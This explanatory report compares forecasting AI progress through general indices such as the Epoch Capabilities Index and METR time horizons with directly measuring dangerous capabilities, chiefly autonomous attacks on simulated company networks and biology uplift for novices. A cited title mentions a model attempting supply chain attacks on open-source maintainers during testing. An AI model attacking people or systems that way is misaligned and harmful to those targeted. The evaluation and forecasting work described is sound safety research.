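# Forecasting general AI progress indices versus forecasting specific dangerous capabilities

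## What does each kind of forecast try to predict?

AI forecasters predict what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Some of their forecasts concern dangerous capabilities, which are abilities of an AI model that could enable serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Forecasters can extrapolate a capability index, a single number per model computed from its results on many tests, and then work out what a given value implies about the dangerous capability. Or they can forecast the dangerous capability directly, from past measurements of it or from expert judgment.

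Both approaches can be used to forecast when an AI model will first complete a simulated attack on a company network without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built such a simulation, called The Last Ones. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, and the Institute estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. Suppose two forecasters take up the question in February 2026, when no model has yet completed the attack.

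### Two ways to a date

The index forecaster starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks, standardised tests that allow comparison between models and over time. The scale is arbitrary, set so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The best models had been gaining about 15 points a year since April 2024. That trend is easy to extend, but the forecaster still has to convert the projected points into an answer to a question about networks.

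One conversion runs through the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. GPT-5's horizon at 50% success was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Epoch AI observed that, when it launched the index, a gain of five points went roughly with one doubling of the horizon. So:

- from 2 hours 17 minutes to 20 hours is log₂(20 ÷ 2.28) ≈ 3.1 doublings
- 3.1 doublings × 5 points ≈ 16 points, which puts the required index value near 166
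- 16 points at 15 a year is a little over a year after GPT-5's release in August 2025

The index-derived forecast is therefore the end of August 2026, give or take a good deal.

The direct forecaster uses only earlier results on the simulation itself. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), the August 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 in February 2026. A straight line through those two points reaches step 32 in early 2030, while constant percentage growth reaches it in early 2027. Neither projection quite fits the question, because both track the average and the question requires only one complete run. The best single run had already covered 22 steps. A forecaster who gave that result much weight would have predicted an earlier date, relying more on judgment than on calculation.

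In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The calculations above all gave dates that were too late, the index one by four to five months and the direct ones by ten months and nearly four years. These errors are weak evidence about which method is better, because the calculations are illustrations done with the answer already known, and other reasonable choices would have moved every date. For instance, the Institute gave Mythos Preview 100 million tokens, and with that budget even Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview was also an unusually large jump in general ability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's own index scores, estimates that two months brought a gain that would normally take half a year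 or more.

The index forecaster assumes that general ability will keep rising at its past rate and that its relationship to skill at network attacks will stay the same. The direct forecaster assumes only that the trend in network attack skill will continue, but has far fewer data points from which to estimate that trend.

### What lies behind a test result

Both kinds of forecast rely on tests of frontier models, which are about as capable as the most advanced models in existence. Developers build such a model in two main stages (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). In pretraining, the model learns patterns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Post-training then refines it, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

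The division matters to forecasters because some measures, such as pretraining loss, cover only the first stage. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things. A forecast of hacking skill based on loss alone would leave out whatever the second stage adds. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when models are used.

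Even a finished model has no single score, because its results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting its best performance through tools, prompts and computing budget. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test in which the consulting firm Booz Allen set 18 models to break into a live corporate network. Only Claude Mythos got to the end, but when the firm gave the 15th-place model an attack harness, software that helps a model carry out an intrusion, that model matched the leader. A low score can therefore mean a weak model or a weak set-up, and a trend line through scores from different set-ups mixes progress in models with progress in testing them.

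Saturation also makes forecasting harder. Once models score near a test's maximum, the test no longer distinguishes between them and forecasters have no trend to extend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. An index combines many benchmarks, so it can continue with hard new tests as old ones saturate. People who test a capability directly have to build a harder test, and each new test starts a new series. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that on the Institute's next test, Zero Energy, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Forecasters can extrapolate very little from such a sudden change.

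### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks (2025)* because the practical meaning of benchmark scores was so unclear. Its researchers pay skilled people to attempt more than a hundred tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long the successful attempts take. They run a model on the same tasks, six times each, and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The curve has this form:

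p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time people need for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. h is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half at t = h. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p(t) equals 0.8, and it can be much shorter. Bengio and colleagues report that on software tasks, the most capable systems had a 50% horizon of just over two hours and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes.

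Hours are easier to grasp than index points, but also easier to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several mistakes. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model works on it, and models usually finish several times faster than humans. The people METR times come to each task without background, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for an experienced employee. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

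In May 2026 METR added a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the index forecaster's calculation goes up to 20 hours. METR also found that horizons in other fields grow at similar exponential rates but from different starting levels. So the doubling rate for software may also apply to network attacks, while the starting point of 2 hours 17 minutes may not.

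### Score, capability and harm

People who discuss AI risk often confuse scores, capabilities and harms. A score is a result on a particular test under particular conditions, such as 3 completions in 10 attempts at The Last Ones. A capability is what the model could do if someone used it on a real target. A harm is damage that someone suffers.

Capability has to be inferred from test scores. The AI Security Institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network. It declined to say whether the model could defeat a well-defended system, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, which supports a bolder inference. Still, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no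 security team was watching and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Tests can also understate ability. Mythos Preview was still improving with more tokens when it reached the Institute's limit.

Inferring the size of a gain in ability from a gain in score is as hard as inferring that ability has improved at all. *General capability*, an essay on the units of AI progress, gives the example that someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is not necessarily 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4. A small increase in score can accompany a large increase in ability, or the reverse.

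Harm requires more than a capable model. Somebody also has to have access to the model, want to misuse it, get past its safeguards and find a target that the attack works on. Any of these can change while the best model's capability stays the same. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, finished The Last Ones in one of 10 attempts, which was no improvement on Mythos Preview. But Moonshot released the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so outsiders can run it on their own machines. A forecast of the first completion does not predict that release, which may matter more for actual break-ins than the first completion did.

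In biology, the concern is often what a person could do with a model's help, so testers measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a design in which novices carry out a simulated sequence of laboratory steps, only some of them with access to a model, and testers compare success rates. Such a study doesn't measure how many people would attempt the real task.

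Developers cannot wait for harm before they act, so they tie their commitments to capabilities. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which a developer or government has said it will act. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world critical systems. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The threshold refers to real systems, but much of the evidence comes from simulated ones, so someone has to judge whether that evidence is enough.

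Predicting harm from either kind of forecast requires assumptions about access, intent and defence. Starting from a general index adds a step, because forecasters must first infer the specific capability from the index.

### Who uses which, and how to compare them

Epoch AI publishes its index to track general progress over periods long enough for individual tests to saturate. It compares the index to an IQ test and acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low while being very capable in its own field. This exception matters when forecasting dangerous capabilities, because a specialised model could be the one that has them. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, which adds private benchmarks, so its values are not comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5 reports the AECI trend alongside separate chemical and biological evaluations.

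The AI Security Institute focuses mostly on specific domains because it has to advise on specific threats, and it has built successively harder cyber tests since 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, asks about particular outcomes. Bengio and colleagues report that experts in one study gave even odds that models would reach 55% accuracy on a problem-solving test by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Many developers do both. The Frontier Model Forum describes a common pattern in which developers clear weaker models by comparing them with earlier models on benchmarks, then run more expensive tests of specific dangers on the rest.

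Comparing the two methods starts with accuracy, which forecasters check in several ways. Error is the distance between forecast and outcome, in months or in points. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. Interval coverage applies the same idea to ranges, so a forecaster's 80% ranges should contain the outcome about 80% of the time, though very wide ranges can achieve high coverage without being informative. These measures need specific forecasts. After the Zero Energy results, the Institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", in a post quoted by Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. That expectation was wrong, but we can't measure its error because it included no date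 or probability. Measuring calibration also requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues find that there are too few for advanced AI.

An accurate forecast is of limited value if nobody can tell what it means. Interpretability is how easily a reader can understand a predicted number and later check it against events. Epoch AI itself says absolute ECI values are meaningless on their own. A forecast such as "Some model will finish The Last Ones by August" can be understood without converting a score, although the reader has to know that no one was defending the network.

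The remaining standard is usefulness for decisions. Sarma and colleagues observe that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. Timing matters too, and predicting a date too late can be worse than predicting it too early. A developer who needs safeguards in place before a model crosses a threshold loses some money and effort if the forecast date is three months too early, but if it is three months too late, the model will already be in use without them.

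## How is a capability index built and extrapolated?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single benchmark can track AI progress over many years. OpenAI's GPT-2 was far better than the original GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The company's later model o3 is better than o1, but both would score close to 100% on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reading. Ho and colleagues therefore placed models and benchmarks on one scale, which let them combine easy and hard tests.

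### The formula

A model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

- C_m is the capability of model m, a single number.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models pass its level of difficulty.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

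The formula gives a score of 50% when a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The score levels off near 100% when capability is far above the difficulty, and near 0% when it is far below. The formula doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any steady rise in capability over the years would not be the result of an assumption.

A benchmark's slope affects how quickly scores on it rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index's public scale. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. If the best models gain 14 index points a year, they will cross that range in 11 months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML.

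The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* traces such differences to the mix of questions. If all the questions are about equally hard, a test measures models near that level precisely but barely measures others. Questions of mixed difficulty cover a wider range of models, but the measurement is noisier because there are fewer questions at each level.

The approach comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who took different exams. Those testers work from each student's answer to each question, but Ho and colleagues used only the average score on each benchmark because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

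### Comparing models that share no test

A small invented case shows how the comparison works. Three models took two tests, and only the middle model took both.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | no result |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% |
| New model | no result | 73% |

Set the easy test's difficulty at 0 and both slopes at 1. Running the formula backwards, the gap between a model and a test is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). So:

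- The old model scored 50% on the easy test, which puts its capability at 0.
- The middle model scored 88% on the easy test, and ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12) ≈ 2, so its capability is 2.
- The middle model scored 27% on the hard test, and ln(0.27 ÷ 0.73) ≈ −1. It is 1 unit below the hard test, whose difficulty is therefore 3.
- The new model scored 73% on the hard test, which puts it 1 unit above that test, at 4.

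The new model is 4 units ahead of the old one, although they have no test in common. The formula also gives estimates for the missing results, about 98% for the new model on the easy test and about 5% for the old model on the hard one.

The comparison depends on the middle model. If it had scored 92% on the easy test, its capability would be 2.4, and the hard test's difficulty and the new model's capability would both rise by 0.4. The result also depends on the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, the new model's capability would be 3 instead of 4, and these four scores aren't enough to determine which slope is right. Reliable estimates need many models that took several of the same tests.

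### Fitting the real scores

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They dropped models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, since these do little to connect the tests. They then estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. They added regularisation, a penalty on large values, because without it the best fit for a model with perfect scores on every test it took would be an infinite capability. The calculation takes a few seconds.

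The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Researchers therefore have to fix the scale themselves, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The estimates barely changed when they used other benchmarks to fix the scale.

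The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are fixed 20 points apart on the public index. The two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of the paper's units equals roughly 24 points on the public index.

In November 2026 Epoch AI kept the formula but changed how it estimates the unknowns in it. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, say the change allows better-justified estimates of uncertainty and direct comparisons between models. Least squares produces one best value for each unknown. A Bayesian fit starts with a wide range of possible values and uses the scores to determine which are plausible. Epoch AI now publishes the average of the plausible capability values for each model, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model's assumptions hold. The fit produces thousands of possible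 sets of capabilities, so an analyst can compare two models by counting how often one has the higher capability.

The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so an erratic benchmark has less influence than a consistent one. It allows for less noise near 0% and 100% than in the middle. A model now needs at least four results between 10% and 90% to get a score, because results near the extremes contain little information. The two fixed points have no interval because they define the scale. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

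### Which benchmarks enter, and who chooses them

Epoch AI selects the benchmarks, looking for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It also keeps some old, easy benchmarks, which fix the positions of early models. Google DeepMind funded the original paper and two of its researchers co-wrote it, but the index is Epoch AI's own product.

The index has grown from 41 to 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' reports for the other 14, most of which are older tests. Developers may publish only flattering results, which is one reason Epoch AI runs its own tests and reports the results whatever they are.

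Two of the listed benchmarks, Cybench and ExploitBench, directly test a dangerous capability, hacking, so the general index already includes a little of what a forecaster might want to predict from it. METR's time horizons are now also an input, so an analyst who converts the index into a time horizon is partly using time horizons to predict time horizons.

Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales the scores. On multiple-choice tests, it sets the score for random guessing to zero. On benchmarks with known errors, it sets the highest achievable score to 100%. For example, the first version of FrontierMath had faults in 43% of its main problem set, so the highest achievable score was 57%, and a raw score of 40% became 70%.

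Models often have several results on the same benchmark, from different amounts of thinking time or different hosting companies, and Epoch AI takes the highest. A model's index value can therefore combine results that no user would get from a single set-up. It is meant to show the upper end of what the model can do, which suits questions about danger because a determined attacker would also look for the best settings. But the original paper left out systems that developers had heavily tuned for one benchmark, such as the many built for software engineering tests. Attackers may build that kind of specialised set-up, as Booz Allen's attack harness showed.

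### The trend

To measure progress at the frontier, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line through only the models that set a record when they came out. Capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or roughly 13 points on the public index.

A single straight line can hide a change in the rate of progress. When Ho and colleagues fitted a line that could bend once, the best fit placed the bend in April 2024, with a slope of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the factor of 2 they had chosen as their test for an acceleration. They also tried the test on simulated data. It usually detected a real doubling within two or three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations in which the rate had not changed, so the bend alone is only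 modest evidence that progress sped up.

Later data make the change look more real. In September 2026 Epoch AI separated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, from earlier models. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the frontier has gained 14 points a year. The best non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, gained 6 points a year. The two periods overlap by several months, so the figures compare two kinds of model more than two periods. The first rate is based on only 13 record-setting models and the second on only 10.

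### Extending the line

The arithmetic of a forecast is simple. The line has the form

index value = a + b × time

where b is the yearly gain and a sets the starting level. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models stood at about 162 on 9 June 2026, the date of the last record in the data. January 2027 was 0.56 years later, and 0.56 × 14.2 ≈ 8 points, so the forecast for 1 January 2027 is 170.

The 90% prediction interval for that date runs from 166 to 176, a range equal to more than eight months of progress at the current rate. Epoch AI constructed it by refitting the line to 500 versions of the index, each from a random resample of the data, and adding the usual scatter of record-setting models around the line. The interval accounts for uncertainty in the line's position and in how far the next record will fall from it, but it assumes that progress will not speed up or slow down.

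In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The September line predicted about 168 for that week, and the upper limit of the interval was about 174. Some of the six-point difference may come from new benchmarks and from the Bayesian method that Epoch AI had introduced a few days earlier.

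Ho and colleagues extended their own line three years, to about 4.4 units in October 2028, and called the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. They say the trend could break if growth in computing power for training slows, which would hold capability back, or if AI systems start to do a good share of AI research, which would push it up. New methods could also make the forecast wrong. A line fitted to the data available in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated capability over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived just then. The researchers deliberately picked that month as close to the worst possible moment for a forecast, so the small error is fairly reassuring, though other surprises could be larger and cause larger errors.

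### Other ways to get one number

Other researchers and companies also reduce many results to a single number, and their methods suit different purposes.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used principal component analysis in their 2024 work on observational scaling laws, which relate the performance of existing models to the computing power used to train them. The first principal component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. The weights come from the data, so nobody has to choose them. But the basic method needs a score for every model on every benchmark, and four-fifths of those scores were missing from the data that Ho and colleagues used.

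Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an index that is a weighted average of benchmark scores. An average is easy to understand, and the company runs every test itself, which makes the results more consistent. But the average doesn't account for difficulty. A rise from 10% to 20% counts as much as a rise from 85% to 95% on the same benchmark, while the formula above, with a slope of 1, would make them worth 0.8 and 1.2 units. And if the company replaces a saturated test with a harder one, the averages fall even though no model has got worse.

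Elo ratings, which originated in chess, need no benchmarks. On sites such as LMArena, people see two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. The ratings then give each model's chance of winning:

chance that model 1 beats model 2 = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁) ÷ 400))

Here R₁ and R₂ are the two models' ratings, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch index, with a second model in place of the benchmark. Elo ratings can't saturate, because there is always another model to beat. But they need a constant supply of human votes, as Ho and colleagues point out, and they reflect what voters like. Most voters couldn't tell whether attack code works, so Elo ratings are a poor starting point for forecasting hacking skills.

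### The case for an index

The best argument for an index like Epoch AI's is that it can outlast the tests it contains. In the invented case, the easy test was useless for measuring the new model, but the middle model's results still linked the easy test to the hard one. Epoch AI can likewise keep adding harder benchmarks, as long as some models take both old and new ones. The AI Security Institute had no such link between The Last Ones and Zero Energy.

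Pooling also makes the index less sensitive to problems with any one benchmark, such as faulty questions or a developer having trained its model on very similar material. Ho and colleagues refitted their formula 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks. The median trend was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. The combined score also predicted METR's time horizons better than a typical single benchmark did.

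An index also takes little work to build, because most of the results already exist. A few ordinary benchmark results are enough to place almost any model, including models that no government institute has tested. By September 2026, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a score of 157, close to that of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

### Objections to its construction

Any index depends on its benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. A benchmark's weight is also partly accidental, since splitting it in half and entering both halves would make it count about twice as much, with the same questions. The refits with random benchmarks left out show that no small group of tests drives the trend, but they can't correct for an ability that the whole collection neglects, because every random selection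 from it will neglect that ability too.

Developers can also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks whose results developers publish with benchmarks whose results they don't. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the published ones, which is less than three months of progress and could easily be due to chance. This suggests that the practice has little effect on the overall trend, but it could still distort comparisons between models. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, tune more aggressively to benchmarks. If so, Kimi K3 may be less capable than GPT-5.4, even though its score is slightly higher. Such errors matter when assessing danger because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release.

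The difficulty of the newest tests is hard to measure because almost every model fails them. With a slope of 1, a model that scores 2% is 3.9 units below a test's difficulty, and one that scores 1% is 4.6 units below it. A difference of one percentage point, perhaps from one lucky answer, therefore changes the estimate by 0.7 units, which is more than a year of progress at the frontier. Near a score of 50%, the same difference changes it by only 0.04 units. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated how hard the newest benchmarks are. Such errors make the index less reliable at the frontier, where forecasters need it most, because the best models' scores depend heavily on the hardest tests. Epoch AI refits everything whenever new results arrive, so the errors shrink with time, but the scores of older models also shift. Anyone who wants to check a forecast later will therefore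 need a copy of the data it started from.

The straightness of the trend depends partly on the curve chosen to predict benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted the scores about equally well. The data therefore don't show which curve is correct, and progress that is steady on a scale from one curve could speed up or slow down on a scale from another. A forecaster can still extend the line, because that requires only a scale on which past progress was regular, but a steady gain of 14 points a year doesn't prove that the underlying capability is growing by equal amounts.

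The most serious objection to using an index to forecast danger is that one number can't describe many abilities. Ho and colleagues tested how well the formula reproduced actual scores. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, capability, difficulty and slope together accounted for an average of 71% of the variation between models. The rest is residuals, the gaps between a model's actual score and the score its general index predicts, and some of them follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, where models work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. This is probably because the models' developers had different priorities in training.

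Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. A model with a general score of 155 might score 160 in mathematics, meaning it does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160. At the current rate of progress, that five-point difference equals about four months of progress.

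## How are dangerous capabilities measured and forecast directly?

Epoch AI's cybersecurity index is narrower than its general index, but it still summarises benchmark scores. Researchers who measure a dangerous capability directly start from a specific harmful act and look for evidence that resembles it. They can test a model's knowledge, set it hands-on tasks, have it carry out a simulated attack from start to finish, run trials of people working with its help, or study harm that has already happened. Methods later in this list produce evidence more relevant to the danger, but they are slower and more expensive, and they give forecasters fewer data points for estimating a trend.

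### Knowledge tests

Biosecurity researchers worry more about a model that can troubleshoot a failing experiment than about one that can recite facts. Götting and colleagues built the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 to measure this practical knowledge. Its questions describe problems in virology laboratories, often with an image, and ask what went wrong or what to do next. Specialists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions matched to their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%.

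A developer can run tests like this, with hundreds of questions, on every new model within a day or so, and forecasters soon have a long series of scores. But Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that such tests cover factual knowledge and short tasks in a tidy digital setting. They leave out manual skill, and they don't show whether a beginner could get the expert answer from the model.

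*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment comparing novices who had only internet access with novices who could also use language models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the first group averaged 5% and the second averaged 28%. Across all the tests, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and assisted novices often came close to experts' scores or beat them. So novices can get specialist answers from a model, at least when they are given a well-formed question.

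### Hands-on tasks

Hacking takes place on computers, so testers can have a model do it instead of asking about it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps a suite of self-contained exercises in which a model must find a weakness in a target system and exploit it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the Institute turns the results into a time horizon like METR's:

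1. The Institute assigns every task a length, the time a cybersecurity expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest.
2. Each model attempts the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. From the success rates, the Institute estimates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, was 16 minutes. This threshold is stricter than METR's usual 50%. In METR's formula the 80% horizon equals h × 0.25^(1 ÷ b), where h is the 50% horizon, so with b = 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A strict threshold makes sense for judging whether a model can work unattended. But an attacker who can easily try again may need only one success in ten, in which case the 80% figure understates what the model can do for them.

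Without the token limit, the latest models succeed so often that the Institute can't calculate a horizon. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so if a model succeeds at everything, any horizon well above 12 hours fits the results. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time, and it completed the sixth every time once the Institute lifted the limit.

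The same limit also distorts the trend. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, plotted models' success against the number of tokens used. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models' success was still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens, 20 times the limit used for the Institute's time horizon. Newer models gained more from large budgets because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A small fixed budget therefore understates the newest models' capabilities most, and a trend drawn through fixed-budget scores will probably be too shallow as well as too low.

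General benchmarks have this problem too, to very different degrees. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit on FrontierMath from one million to ten million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, while on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, tokens beyond 16,000 added almost nothing. They recommend publishing the whole curve of scores against token limits instead of one score. Scores at high limits help estimate what well-funded attackers could do, and scores at low limits help estimate what everyone else could do.

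Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, built a similar measure with the help of ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm used 291 tasks and METR's method, with a 50% success rate. The horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in 2026. It doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period and every 5.7 months since 2024. Those figures assume two million tokens. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, a gain that would take ten months at the 5.7-month doubling rate.

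The Institute's own estimate in February 2026 was a doubling every 4.7 months, which is not far from Lyptus's estimate and close to the 4.2 months that the Institute calculated from METR's software results. The estimates are similar across three sets of tasks, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on any one set. All three rely on the same method, though, so they would share any fault in it.

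Suites also differ in how much room they have left. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, one of the hacking tests in Epoch AI's index, as Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The security company Irregular has a harder suite, FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

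| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the labels evidently don't match what models find difficult. This makes the labels a poor guide to how long the Elite challenges will remain unsolved, and the bottom row weak evidence that the hardest work is still far off.

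### Simulated networks

Exercises test skills one at a time, but a real intruder has to plan, combine many steps and recover from mistakes. The Institute's simulated networks test whether a model can do all of that. The first two, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, were both small, undefended networks in which the model starts with a foothold inside.

The version of Mythos Preview that the Institute first tested finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version finished it in 6 of 10 and was the first to finish Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. A forecast about "Mythos Preview" could therefore have resolved differently depending on which version counted. Some of the rise from 3 to 6 may also be luck, because a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

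The Institute left these networks out of its time horizon estimate because it had only two of them. It instead tracks the average number of steps models complete in The Last Ones at each token budget. This measure gives partial credit to models that don't finish, though the steps may differ in difficulty.

The Institute then spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a network that imitates the systems of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. The Institute considers it significantly harder but can't say by how much. Constantin reports that the Institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. On 1 December 2026, the Institute reported results from its first use of the network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. Thesis9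 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a success rate of at least 78% on this network, with 95% confidence. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because the Institute tested only one. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an intruder has fewer ways in but also less to navigate. The set-up error that gave the models a head start makes the result even harder to generalise. In the next version, the Institute plans to test breaking in and moving around inside the network separately.

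The Institute reports that both successful models did original security research by forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its simulations before. A pass rate would not show this. A test can reveal a new kind of behaviour only if it gives the model enough freedom to show it.

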